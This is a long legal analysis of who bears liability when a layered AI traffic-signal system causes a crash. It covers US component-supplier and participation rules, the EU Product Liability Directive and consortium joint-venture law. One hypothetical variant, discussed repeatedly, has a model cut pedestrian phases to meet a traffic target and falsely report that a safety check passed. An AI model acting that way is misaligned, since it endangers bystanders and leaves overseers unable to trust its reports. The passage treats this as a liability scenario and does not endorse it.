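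The comments to section 5 also cover parts much more complex than bolts, such as a truck chassis that one buyer may turn into a cement mixer and another into a refuse truck. The seller of the chassis is not ordinarily liable for leaving out a safety feature that only one of these uses needs. Even a part that powers the whole product can be a component. In a case that later reached the Fifth Circuit, about deaths linked to a generator, the trial court treated Fuji, the engine's maker, as a component supplier.

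But the model in the traffic system sets the signal timings, so it largely determines how the product behaves, whereas an engine does not determine where a truck goes. The application company can also check a bolt or an engine against a specification before using it, but no test it could run on the model would rule out different behaviour in service. Developers also train general tendencies into their models, such as following instructions or reporting results honestly, and these carry over into every product that uses the model.

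The chassis example suggests a way to separate the two sorts of failure. A safeguard that matters in only one use is the responsibility of whoever adapts the model for that use. A minimum green time for pedestrians, for example, matters only to a model that controls traffic signals. A failure that would be dangerous in nearly every use looks much more like a defect in the model itself. Falsely reporting that a check has passed is such a failure, because it is dangerous in a hospital, a bank or a signal cabinet. Courts have not adopted this test for AI, but it follows fairly directly from the existing comments, and it would leave developers responsible for much of what people usually mean by alignment.

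*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, goes further. It draws on the law of raw materials and components to identify factors that courts should consider:

- the relative expertise of the different firms;
- the point in the AI lifecycle at which safety measures would be most efficient;
- the context in which the system operates;
- whether the supplier should have foreseen the specific use and its risks;
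- how far each firm participated in the outcome that caused the harm.

For false reports, expertise and efficiency both point to the developer, because correcting the model once in training is probably cheaper than having every buyer build software to catch the errors. For the pedestrian phases, they point to the application company. The article departs furthest from the older cases on foreseeability. Those cases do not require a supplier to anticipate how a sound part might become dangerous in another firm's design. A court that gave foreseeability much weight would be changing the rule, though perhaps with good reason where the developer advertises its model for controlling equipment.

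Another option is to rely less on product liability. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence should be the main basis for claims over these models because it is more flexible. A court could then ask what a careful developer would have done, without first deciding whether to treat the model as a component like a bolt.

### How much help counts as substantial participation

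If the model is not itself defective, the developer's liability depends on what it did to help build the system. Under the Restatement's comment on participation, which the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted along with the rule, a supplier participates substantially if the buyer invites it to design a component specifically to work as part of the finished product, or to help change the product to fit the component. Playing a substantial role in deciding which component best suits the product may also count as substantial participation. Designing a component to the buyer's specifications is not enough alone, and neither is providing technical services or advice.

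Publishing documentation and answering an engineer's questions should therefore be safe for the developer. So should offering an automated fine-tuning service, where the application company uploads its own examples and gets back an adjusted model, because that company makes all the important choices. The developer is less safe if its staff choose the training reward for the traffic agent, decide which checks it needs, or redesign the application around the model. A salesperson who studies the city's junctions and recommends a particular model might also be taking part, under the example about choosing the component.

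Participation is harder to judge when the component is a custom model. Designing a component specifically for the product counts as participation, but designing one to the buyer's specifications does not, and a custom model could easily fit both descriptions. The answer seems to depend on who worked out how the model would fit into the system. The National Law Review reports a case under Ohio law in which the maker of a brake-system switch had held discussions about the system, and the court still applied the doctrine in its favour. Discussing a design is therefore not enough to count as taking part in it.

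Consortia make participation easier to prove. A hardware supplier or model developer that helped select the other parts of a pre-set package for the American export programme will struggle to claim that it only sold a component. Membership alone shouldn't prove participation, since a firm can join a consortium and then deliver a standard product without helping to design the package.

### The penalty for helping

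The participation rule is awkward because a model developer that sends engineers to make the system safer may become liable for the whole product, while one that only sells its model is not liable unless the model is defective.

Suppose the developer could spend €100,000 helping to design pedestrian safeguards, which would cut the chance of the €12 million crash from 5 percent to 2 percent. The expected loss would fall from €600,000 to €240,000, so the help is worth its cost. But the developer expects to pay nothing if it stays out of the design. If it helps, it spends €100,000 and may also have to bear the remaining expected loss of €240,000.

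The firms can deal with this in their contract, but only if the application company recognises the risk and has the money. Without the developer's help, the application company faces the whole €600,000. It could pay the developer €400,000 to help and to accept the remaining risk, and both would be better off. Or it could promise an indemnity, so that the developer risks nothing by helping, but an indemnity from a company in Character.AI's position would be worth very little.

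Defenders of the rule can also say that a developer gets less protection than it might seem from staying out of the integration. The developer remains liable if its model is defective, and perhaps for negligence if it knew of a danger that its buyer didn't. Taking part in the integration doesn't by itself make the developer liable, because the injured person still has to show that the integration made the product defective, and good help makes such a defect less likely.

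These answers are reasonable, but they don't remove the problem. The Restatement protects a developer that gives advice, so a developer can explain risks and suggest tests. That protection ends at about the point where the developer's engineers start designing and testing the system with the application company's engineers. Yet this joint work is the help most likely to prevent a failure that only appears when the layers run together. A well-advised developer might reasonably send a long document instead of an engineer. Ramakrishnan raises a similar worry that tort liability in general can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks.

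*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog soon after the Garcia ruling, raised a broader objection. Goldman, who says he is not an expert on product liability, read the decision as suggesting that any developer that lets others build on its model could be strictly liable for what they build. Developers might then offer only their own products, which would concentrate the industry further. This reading goes too far, because the judge said that merely using similar, publicly available technology would not make Google a component supplier, and she relied on an allegedly close relationship. Still, if access to cloud servers counts as participation, it is hard to say which commercial model developers would be outside the rule. The best-known evidence on whether suppliers withdraw from a market under such pressure comes from medical implants.

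### Applying the rule to the traffic-signal case

In variant 1, the chip itself was defective, so the hardware supplier is liable whether or not it helped design the system. The supplier might argue that the application company should have planned for occasional errors, but that argument is weak when one bad chip corrupts results without triggering an alarm.

The misaligned model in variant 2 is a harder case, and the two things it did may lead to different answers. The developer will say that cutting the pedestrian phases was an integration problem, since the application company gave the model a traffic target and never mentioned pedestrians. It can cite an old Tennessee case about collapsed bleachers, in which the lumber supplier was not liable because it did not know what the buyer was building and had not recommended the inferior grade of wood. That comparison fails if the developer advertised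 its model for traffic control. The false report is easier to treat as a defect in the model itself, because honest reporting matters in almost any product. The bystanders would still have to satisfy the design-defect test and show that a true report would have led somebody to step in before the crash.

Variant 3 closely resembles the press with its light curtain switched off. The developer called for a safety check, but the application company left it out, which made the finished system dangerous. On these facts the developer is probably not liable, because its model was sound when used as instructed and it took no part in the decision to omit the check. But if its engineers had worked on the integration and agreed to drop the check to save time, they would have participated in the decision that made the system defective.

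In variant 4 every part works, so the hardware supplier and the model developer can be liable only if they took part in the integration. Most of the answer depends on who compressed the model:

- If the application company did it alone with public tools, both suppliers probably escape and the bystanders are left with the application company.
- If the hardware supplier's engineers compressed the model to fit their chips and tuned it for this system, the hardware supplier participated in the step that caused the defect, even though its chips were perfect.
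- If the developer supplied a compressed version because the application company specified a maximum size, it can say that it only built to specification. That defence weakens if the developer also advised that the smaller version was suitable for traffic control.

The brake-switch case suggests that the doctrine could defeat the bystanders' claim here. The switch was dangerous only when its circuit was always live, it was installed in the wrong position and there was a strong enough vacuum in the brakes, yet the doctrine still protected its maker. *DeVries* gives the bystanders another argument, if state courts follow it. A supplier whose chips could run this model only in compressed form arguably sold a product that required the dangerous combination, and would have had to warn about it. But that duty applies only if the supplier knew or had reason to know that the combination was likely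 to be dangerous. A supplier that never tested the compressed model has a better defense to this claim than one that tested it, saw that it held traffic back less often, and said nothing.

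## Which firms are strictly liable under the EU Product Liability Directive

Bystanders injured in an EU city would usually find it easier to choose whom to sue than bystanders in the United States. Under Article 8 of the EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the manufacturer of the finished system is liable for a defect in any layer it agreed to include. The bystanders can also sue the manufacturer of the defective layer. If either manufacturer is outside the EU, the bystanders can sue certain firms that brought its product into the EU.

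### The manufacturer of the finished system

Article 8 first makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable. Under Article 4, a manufacturer can be a firm that develops or produces the product, has somebody else design or make it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its own name or trademark on it. In the traffic-signal case, the application company is the manufacturer of the whole system because it combines the layers. It can't avoid a claim by showing that another firm made the faulty chip.

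The manufacturer's liability extends to components integrated within its control, and both "component" and "control" are broad terms. Components include any item connected to the product, even if it isn't built in, and any related service, meaning a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. A model running on a server on another continent can therefore be a component of a signal cabinet in Lyon.

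The product's manufacturer has control if it adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or if it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control for as long as it can supply updates. According to the recitals, a manufacturer consents if it presents another firm's component as part of its product, but not if it merely makes a connection technically possible, recommends certain brands or doesn't forbid others. If the city's engineers plug in a traffic-forecasting service that the application company has never heard of, the service is outside the company's control, but it would be within that control if the company's brochure listed it as part of the package.

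The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform objects to this idea of control. Its senior vice-president, Scévole de Cazotte, said the idea ignores how software works, because software keeps developing and its features depend on how people use it (Bertuzzi, 2024, *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*). The objection has some force for a developer that could in theory send an update to thousands of buyers but knows little about any of them. It is much weaker for a developer that runs the model itself and can quickly change or withdraw it.

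A firm that sells the bundle under its own name is also liable for the whole system, even if it built none of the layers. According to the recitals, this is because its name suggests that it took part in production or accepts responsibility for the product. In the American export programme, an anchor member therefore doesn't become a manufacturer just by leading the consortium and submitting the proposal, but it probably does if the system carries its logo. It is less clear whether a model developer becomes one when a small label identifies its model as part of the system, since most people would take the label to mean that the developer made the model, not the traffic system.

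### Makers of defective components

The maker of a component is liable if the component was defective, it made the finished product defective, and the product's manufacturer controlled the component's integration. The manufacturer is still liable too, so the bystanders can sue both firms.

Article 8 has no equivalent of the American rule on substantial participation. In the EU, a model developer that sends engineers to help with the pedestrian safeguards does not become liable as a component maker if its model is sound. Helping therefore carries less risk of liability than under American law, but a supplier that does much of the design work could still be said to "develop" the finished system, which would make it a manufacturer of the whole. The Directive doesn't specify how much work that would take.

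Under Article 11, a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design, or to instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. Under the American rule, the injured person has to prove that the supplier participated.

The part about instructions covers only what the application company told the developer, such as "give us a version that fits in this much memory". A traffic target that the application company types into the system is an instruction to the model, and the developer may never see it. The developer would therefore have to argue that the target is part of the finished system's design, which seems reasonable.

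The defence has no explicit exception for a component maker that realised the instructions were dangerous. A developer that receives a bad specification, follows it and says nothing may therefore avoid strict liability. It could still face a negligence claim, because the Directive leaves national rules on fault in place. But the injured person would have to prove what the developer knew, and the rule gives the developer little reason to put its doubts in writing.

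Component makers can also use the general defence that the defect appeared after their product went on the market. This mainly helps developers that have handed over the weights and did not agree to the later change. Another defence covers manufacturers that never placed the product on the EU market. A chipmaker might try it after selling chips to an American server company without knowing where they would end up, but a member of an export consortium would struggle to make that argument to a European court.

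### Models reached over the internet

An application company's software often sends requests to a model on the developer's servers, so the company doesn't possess the model it uses. The model could then count as a component, a related service or a separate product. These categories overlap, since a related service is one kind of component.

Whether the model is classed as software or a service makes almost no difference to a claim against the application company. The European Law Institute explains that once software is a component of something else, nobody has to decide which it is, because the definition of a component covers both. The application company chose the model and built the system around it, so the model is within its control.

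The label could matter more to the developer. Article 8 makes the "manufacturer" of a defective component liable, but Article 4 lists providers of related services as a separate kind of economic operator. This wording is unclear enough that a developer could argue that it provides a service and is therefore not a manufacturer. The argument looks weak, because the definition of a component includes related services and, according to the recitals, the purpose was to extend strict liability to them.

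That argument doesn't arise if the model is itself a product, as cloud software can be, because the recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The application company is the model's user under the institute's tests of who uses the software, so the developer has supplied a product. Product status would also help the bystanders if the city had connected the model without the application company's approval, because under the recitals they could then claim against the developer only if the model was a product in its own right.

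Developers could also argue, according to Bertuzzi, that a model's output is only information. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. The institute would limit that ruling to information that a system merely displays. In its example, a home remedy for a skin disease gives an application time of eight hours instead of eight minutes. A platform that shows another person's post with this mistake is in the same position as the newspaper. If the platform's AI system writes the remedy itself, the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. The signal timings are the model's own output and control equipment directly, so *Krone* shouldn't help the developer much.

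Liability is less certain if the application company runs the lights for the city as a service. In *Veedfald* (2001), a public hospital made a defective fluid for a patient in another hospital under the same authority. The Court of Justice held that the fluid had been put into circulation even though nobody had marketed it. By extension, a company that develops defective software for its own use can be liable as the software's manufacturer, even though the Directive does not cover the service the company provides. The institute thinks this might not hold where the software and the service are closely interwoven.

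A service provider that only uses another firm's product is less exposed to liability under the product rules. The court held in 2011 that a hospital was not liable under them for a defective heated mattress made by another firm. The same reasoning should protect a city that bought the traffic system and uses it as delivered, but it may not protect the city from a claim under national law on public authorities.

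### Open-source models

The Directive's exclusion for non-commercial open-source software protects only the original developer. An application company that builds a non-commercial open-source model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects.

This exclusion probably does not cover all open-weight models. The recitals describe software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute. A model may not fit that description if its developer publishes only the weights, or if its licence prohibits certain uses. Supply is also commercial if the developer charges for the software, or takes personal data in exchange and uses them for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

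Posting a model in an open repository is not commercial in itself. The difficult case is a large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, the app developer Januschewsky (2026) considers a smaller case, a free tool on a company's website. He thinks it probably falls outside the exclusion because the business context matters more than the price of zero, but he isn't sure. The recitals give him some support, since they treat products that a firm gives away in a sponsoring campaign as commercial.

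In the American export programme, the firm that supports an open-weight model sells its work. It would therefore find it hard to claim the Directive's exclusion for non-commercial open-source software for the version it supplies, whether or not the original developer could claim it.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A developer can use the development-risk defence only if the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect, so the developer can't rely on having missed published research.

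Article 11 is less clear about the date at which knowledge is judged. It refers to the moment the product went on the market "or" the period in which it was within the manufacturer's control. Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027, researchers publish a test in 2028 that reveals hidden false reporting, and the developer still runs the model in 2029. The developer would want to rely on what people knew in 2027. One recital mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the developer has to keep up with the research, but another repeats the "or". The stricter reading would be better for alignment because it would give developers a reason to run new tests on models already in use.

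A firm can use this defence even when the defect is in software within its control. The exception for such software, in Article 11(2), applies only to the separate defence that the defect appeared after the product went on the market. Some summaries, including one on the law blog Product Law Perspective, mistakenly apply the exception to this defence, which would rule it out for nearly every hosted AI model.

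The defence also varies by country, because Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that exclude it, or exclude it for specific types of product on public-interest grounds. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Finland's draft law omits the defence, while Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and six other states keep it. A developer might therefore be liable for a crash caused by an undiscoverable fault in Finland but not in Germany.

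### Manufacturers outside the EU

An American manufacturer is liable under the Directive, but a bystander may find it hard to collect money from a company with no assets in Europe. If a manufacturer of the product or a component is outside the EU, Article 8 therefore adds other firms that the bystander can sue:

- the importer, which places a product from outside the EU on the EU market;
- the authorised representative, which is established in the EU and has a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer;
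- the fulfilment service provider, but only if there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU. This is a business that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching without owning the goods.

The list works well for a container of servers but less well for a model that the city accesses over the internet. Nobody stores or dispatches the model, and if the American company supplies it directly, there may be no separate importer. The city doesn't seem to be an importer either if it buys the system for its own use, because it doesn't supply it to anyone. Unless the developer has appointed a representative, the bystanders might have nobody in Europe to sue over the model.

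A local partner often fills this gap. If it buys the package from the American consortium and resells it to the city, it is probably the importer and therefore liable for the whole system, including layers it has never examined. If it combines the layers itself, it may be the manufacturer. If it only installs equipment that the city bought directly, it may be neither. The export programme generally doesn't require a consortium to name its local partners in the proposal, so the proposal may not name the firm that is easiest to sue in Europe.

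Other resellers are distributors, whose liability is more limited. If the injured person can't identify a liable firm in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one, or to name the distributor that supplied the product to it. The distributor is liable only if it fails to do so within a month. Denmark plans to be stricter. Freeman and colleagues report that its draft law would also make distributors liable for product damage unless they proved that neither they nor any firm further up the supply chain had been negligent.

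### Firms that modify the system

Under Article 8(2), a firm counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. Where they set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

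Fine-tuning a general-purpose model to run traffic lights could meet both conditions, and so could compressing it until it becomes less cautious. But if the developer's risk assessment already covered compression, compressing the model may not count as a substantial modification. Awkwardly for a safety rule, a developer that carefully anticipates what buyers will do could then find it harder to pass responsibility to them.

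Under the directive, a manufacturer that authorises a modification keeps control of the product, and a licence that expressly permits fine-tuning looks like authorisation. A developer could argue that giving thousands of strangers general permission to modify a model isn't control in any ordinary sense. If courts reject that argument, developers that sell adaptable models will struggle to blame a defect on a buyer's fine-tuning, unless the component maker's defence applies. The firm that did the fine-tuning would usually still be liable as the manufacturer of the system it sells.

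The same rules apply to software updates and systems that keep learning. If a system changes substantially through its own learning, the recitals treat it as a new product from the moment of the change. A modifier has one defence of its own, which is to prove that the damage came from a part of the product that its work did not affect.

Even the city could become a manufacturer if its engineers retrained the agent without the supplier's consent and put it back into service. Putting a product into service counts only if done in the course of a commercial activity, but the directive's recitals include products made for publicly funded services. A city that wants to avoid strict liability would probably be safer leaving retraining to its supplier.

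### The traffic-signal system in an EU city

Suppose all three suppliers are American, and the application company sells the system under its own name to a European partner, which resells it to the city. If the finished system is defective, the bystanders can sue both the application company and the European partner in all four variants. The partner is liable as importer even though it did not help design any layer. The variants differ in whether the hardware supplier and the model developer are also liable.

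In variant 1, the hardware supplier is liable as the maker of a defective component. It would struggle to blame the system's design for a chip that corrupts results without raising an alarm. If the chip is in a rented data centre, the computing service may also be a defective related service, making the cloud company another possible defendant. The recitals exclude internet access from related services because the manufacturer doesn't control it, but they don't mention cloud computing, which the application company chooses and pays for. A cloud provider whose machines worked properly would face little risk of liability, unlike Google in the Garcia ruling.

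In variant 2, the bystanders can sue the developer if the misaligned model was defective. The developer will probably use the component maker's defence and blame the shorter pedestrian phases on the traffic target, since the application company chose the target and set no minimum. This defence may well work for the pedestrian phases, but it is much less convincing for the false report, because the system's design included no instruction to misstate checks. A court may then have to decide whether the defence fails when the product's design explains only part of the defect, which the wording of Article 11 doesn't settle.

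The same defence fits Variant 3 almost perfectly. Even if a court found the model defective because it needed an outside check to be safe, the developer could show that the application company had designed the system without the check the documents required. The bystanders would probably have to collect damages from the application company or the importer.

In variant 4, the bystanders' choice of defendants depends on who compressed the model:

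- If the application company did it, the developer can argue that the original model was sound, or that the application company's design caused the defect. The hardware supplier delivered working chips and is very unlikely to be liable.
- If the developer did it because the application company had specified a maximum size, the developer can rely on those instructions. That defence is weaker if the developer itself proposed the size.
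- If the hardware supplier's engineers did it, they produced a new version of the model. Their company could be liable as its manufacturer even though its chips were perfect.
- If the European partner did it after delivery, with the application company's approval, the change was within the application company's control. The application company then can't defend itself by saying that the defect appeared after the sale.

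### Transposition and older products

A directive does not apply directly to private firms, so each member state has to write it into national law. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many states looked likely to miss it. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

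Germany has since adopted its law. Its parliament first debated the bill, which reforms a 1989 act, on 4 March, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). Januschewsky reports that parliament passed the law on 8 October and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. In Austria, the justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December. At least four states had therefore adopted their laws by early December. The number may be higher, because the Netherlands and Slovakia were also aiming for the autumn.

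If a member state is late in adopting the Directive into national law, bystanders there may have to rely on the old law for a while, though courts should interpret it in line with the Directive as far as the old law's wording allows. The European Commission can also take legal action against the state. When it did so over several other directives in September, it first sent letters of formal notice and gave governments two months to respond, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

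The new rules cover products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. The Directive originally referred to products marketed "after 9 December", while the 1985 rules covered those marketed before that date, so products marketed on 9 December fell under neither set of rules. Reed Smith notes that a correction changed the wording to "after December 8".

Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Those rules would therefore apply to a traffic signal system that a city installed in November 2026, even though lawyers disputed whether they covered software. Injured people can generally claim for ten years after a product goes on the market, so the old rules could matter until late 2036. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) suggests that any substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules. A routine update probably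 isn't enough, because the recitals treat only substantially modified products as new. Replacing the system's model with a more capable one that behaves differently at junctions might well count as a substantial modification.

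## When a consortium counts as a joint venture

Under the product rules, a firm pays mainly for defects in what it made, sold or helped to design. If the members of a consortium are joint venturers, American law can also make each of them pay for what the others did wrong. A hardware supplier whose chips had no defects could then owe the bystanders €12 million because the application company left out a safety check.

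### What makes a joint venture

Business people use the term "joint venture" loosely. Hurt (2022), in slides for a legal conference, lists three common meanings: a partnership with one narrow activity, any business with several owners, and a long-term contract that benefits everyone who signs it. Of these, only a partnership normally makes its members liable for each other.

American tort law also has the related idea of a joint enterprise. A comment to section 491 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, gives it four elements:

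1. an agreement among the members, which can be implied;
2. a common purpose;
3. a "community of pecuniary interest" in that purpose, meaning a financial stake that the members hold in common;
4. an equal right to a voice in running the enterprise, which gives each member an equal right of control.

States distinguish joint ventures from joint enterprises in different ways. In the Kansas case *Cullip v Domann*, the two have essentially the same elements, except that only a joint venture is a business. Texas, by contrast, requires a joint enterprise to have a financial purpose. In *Stock v. Fife* (1982), the Massachusetts Appeals Court described joint enterprise in tort as "narrowly defined and narrowly applied".

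Many courts also require an agreement to share profits before they find a joint venture. In *George A. Tackett v. James Dorthan Gilmer* (1973), two Arkansas farmers swapped labour and equipment, which helped each earn more on his own farm. They were not joint venturers, because they had not agreed to share those earnings. A chipmaker that sells more chips when an application becomes popular is in much the same position.

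### Shared control and shared money in two Texas cases

A Texas case about a car-pool lane is quite similar to the traffic-signal case. In December 1993 a driver going the wrong way in a Houston lane hit Luke and Margaret Able's minivan head-on, and two people died. A jury found the driver and Metro, the local transit authority, each half responsible, and found that the state transport department had not been negligent. In *Texas Department of Transportation v. Able* (2000), the Texas Supreme Court still upheld a judgment against the department for $500,000, the most the law allowed, because the department and Metro ran the lanes as a joint enterprise.

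Much of the evidence of control came from a management team that included both agencies. The team met monthly, oversaw operations and wrote rules for running the lanes safely, and both agencies had to agree to any change in the operating plans. The department argued that Metro handled the daily work. The court replied that a member can't escape liability by delegating the part of the enterprise that caused the injury. It contrasted an earlier case in which a radio station had promoted a nightclub's cheap drinks. The station was not in a joint enterprise with the club because it had no say over whom the club served.

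Three justices dissented in *Able* because they thought that the state had superior rather than equal control and that nobody builds public roads for financial gain.

In *St. Joseph Hospital v. Wolff* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court made the financial element harder to prove. A trainee surgeon from a Houston hospital's programme was working in Austin when a patient in his care suffered severe brain damage. The jury put the damages at $9.5 million and found a joint enterprise between the hospital and the foundation that supervised the trainee in Austin. The court rejected that finding because the hospital and the foundation had never agreed to share any money the programme brought in.

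Under the opinion, which only a plurality of the justices joined, benefiting from the same business isn't enough. A baker gains when a hot dog stand sells more hot dogs, but the baker and the stand's owner do not hold that gain in common. Suppliers, wholesalers and franchisors are usually in the baker's position. Sharing costs isn't enough either. The shared interest and the shared control must also concern the same project, so a model developer and an application company that split the profits of one product and jointly manage a different one would not meet the test.

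*Wolff* and *Able* are hard to reconcile. The *Able* court relied on pooled resources and expected savings, which look much like shared costs. The *Wolff* court distinguished *Able* by pointing to documents describing an expected economic gain from the joint work. Presumably, lawyers for injured people will cite *Able* and lawyers for suppliers will cite *Wolff*.

### Why members answer for each other

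In law, each member of a joint venture acts as an agent of the others, so the others are liable for its wrongs much as an employer is liable for an employee's. The Supreme Court of California has described joint venturers as mutual agents, in a relationship close to a limited partnership.

State partnership statutes set out the same rule in more detail. Under the *Delaware Revised Uniform Partnership Act* and California's *Corporations Code section 16202*, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to. In Delaware, anyone who receives a share of the profits is presumed to be a partner, but a share of gross returns does not by itself create a partnership.

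Suppose the city pays €10 million for its system and the consortium's costs are €8 million. A model developer that takes 20 percent of the price gets €2 million whatever the costs are, and is probably just a supplier. If it instead takes 20 percent of the €2 million profit, it gets €400,000 and the presumption applies. It can still avoid the presumption by showing that the money was payment for its services as an independent contractor or another listed payment, such as rent or loan interest.

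Under the Delaware Code, a partnership is liable for a partner's wrongful acts in the ordinary course of its business. The partners are jointly and severally liable for what the partnership owes, unless the claimant agrees otherwise. An injured person must normally try to collect from the partnership's assets before a partner's, but not if the partnership is bankrupt or the partner is independently liable.

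Partners are liable only for acts within the partnership's own business, which matters for large companies. In *Doctors Hospital at Renaissance, Ltd. v. Andrade*, the Texas Supreme Court held that a partnership that owned a hospital was not liable for a patient's treatment by a doctor who was one of its partners, because treating patients was not the partnership's business. Likewise, a chipmaker's partners in a traffic-signal partnership wouldn't be liable for chips it sells to a hospital.

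### Four ways to organise the bundle

In an unincorporated joint venture, the members sell the system together without forming a company. If they share profits and control, they are probably partners, and each can be liable for the whole loss.

The consortium's members could instead set up a jointly owned limited liability company to sign the contract with the city. The Delaware partnership act does not treat a body formed under another statute as a partnership, and the owners of a limited liability company do not owe its debts merely because they own it. But each owner remains liable for its own wrongs, such as a hardware supplier selling the company a defective chip.

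A prime contractor signs the city's contract and buys the other layers from subcontractors. It answers to the city for all the work and, as the seller of the finished system, to the bystanders for defects in it. The subcontractors answer for their own layers. Supervision does not by itself change this. Under a rule from *Shaffer v. Acme Limestone* (1999), which the West Virginia Judiciary (2023) quotes, a client can inspect the work, stop it and order changes without altering its relationship with an independent contractor. Directing the work more closely is riskier because, as the Texas Supreme Court explains in *Renaissance Medical Foundation v. Rebecca Lugo*, an employer is liable for its employees' wrongs at work if it has the right to control the details and methods of that work.

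In a teaming agreement, which comes earlier in the process, firms agree to pursue a contract together, settle who will lead and who will supply what, and usually declare that they are not partners. If they win, they normally sign a prime contract and subcontracts. The declaration gives them little protection if they then run the project as co-owners.

### When a disclaimer fails

The leading recent case on disclaimers is *Energy Transfer Partners, L.P. v. Enterprise Products Partners, L.P.*, a dispute between two pipeline companies. Shearman & Sterling's *Texas Supreme Court Reaffirms Freedom of Contract and Rejects Partnership by Ambush* (2020) recounts that the companies discussed a pipeline from Oklahoma to the Gulf Coast in 2011, but Enterprise later built one with a competitor. Energy Transfer sued, and a jury found that the two had become partners through their conduct. Their preliminary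 documents had said that neither company would be bound until both boards approved and they signed final agreements, which never happened. The Texas Supreme Court enforced those conditions and found no partnership.

This helps firms much more against each other than against injured strangers. The court framed the question as whether companies can agree on such conditions "as between themselves", and the bystanders at the junction were not part of any agreement. Even between the companies, the protection can be lost, because firms can waive or modify such conditions through their words or conduct, according to a summary on Mondaq. Energy Transfer, however, had not obtained the jury finding it needed on that point.

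An older Texas decision, *Coastal Plains v. Micrea* (1978), is more useful to the bystanders. According to Midpage's summary of *Energy Transfer* (2020), the court in *Coastal Plains* treated disclaimers as persuasive when they are consistent with the substance of the arrangement. If a consortium disclaims partnership but splits profits and votes on every important decision, its disclaimer doesn't match the substance. The Supreme Court of California also accepts that the parties' acts over time can imply an agreement to form a joint enterprise.

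### Liability without a partnership

Firms can also share liability for doing something wrong together. Section 876 of the Second Restatement covers a firm that commits a wrong under a common plan with another, or that knows the other is breaching a duty and gives it substantial help. The claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies relied on the second ground, knowingly helping. In variant 3, this rule could make the model developer liable if its engineers agreed to drop the safety check to meet a deadline, knowing this was careless.

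It would rarely reach a firm that only sells standard chips or cloud services. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court applied similar principles to an anti-terrorism statute and refused to hold social media companies liable for an attack merely because the group responsible had used services open to almost anyone.

Branding can also create liability. Under the apparent-manufacturer rule in section 14 of the Third Restatement, a firm that sells another company's product as its own has the same liability as the manufacturer. The rule matters most in states that otherwise protect sellers who did not make the product. In *Rublee v. Carrier* (2018), the Washington Supreme Court let a jury decide whether Pfizer was the apparent manufacturer of its subsidiary's asbestos products, because Pfizer's name and logo appeared on the packaging.

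The American rule is narrower than the EU's brand rule because it generally requires the firm to sell or distribute the product. It doesn't cover a company that only licenses its trademark, although the comments to section 14 would make such a company liable if it participated substantially in design, manufacture or distribution. An anchor member that resells the whole package under its own name fits the rule well, but a model developer whose logo only appears in the brochure doesn't.

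The broadest theory comes from *Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc* (1972), a federal case in New York about eighteen accidents in which blasting caps injured children. The families sued the manufacturers and their trade association, alleging that the explosives industry had put no warnings on individual caps. According to LexPlug's summary of the rule, when a few producers jointly control a risk through a trade association and follow common safety standards, an injured person who can't identify the manufacturer may sue them together. Each defendant then has to disprove that it caused the injury.

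Later courts have mostly read *Hall* narrowly. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court refused to extend it to a drug that around 200 companies had made. *Hall* also fits a consortium badly, because the members make different layers and everybody knows who made which. It would better fit several model developers that adopted the same inadequate safety standard through an industry body, but even then the injured person would usually know whose model was running. If courts revived *Hall*, they would have to be careful not to discourage firms from setting safety standards together.

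### German consortia and public buyers

German construction firms often form an *Arbeitsgemeinschaft*, a consortium for a single project. It is normally a civil-law partnership, which needs no registration. In 2001, in a case about such a consortium, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the partnership could sue and be sued and that its members were liable for its debts. In 2003, the court extended this liability to wrongs committed by a managing partner. Section 721 of the German Civil Code, in force since 2024, makes the partners personally liable as joint debtors, and a contrary agreement among them does not bind outsiders.

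One version closely resembles a layered AI bundle. The members form a partnership that holds the client's contract and subcontracts part of the work to each member. Among themselves, each firm bears the risk of its own part, but the client can hold any of them liable for the whole. German builders generally accept this liability from the start, whereas an American consortium may not find out whether it was a partnership until after an accident.

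A public buyer can reduce the uncertainty through its contract. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, a public authority can't require a group of firms to adopt a particular legal form to bid, but it can require one after awarding the contract if that is necessary for satisfactory performance. If a bidder relies on another firm's financial strength, the authority can also require both to be jointly liable for carrying out the contract. The World Bank's standard bidding documents go further and make all members of a joint venture jointly and severally liable for the entire contract.

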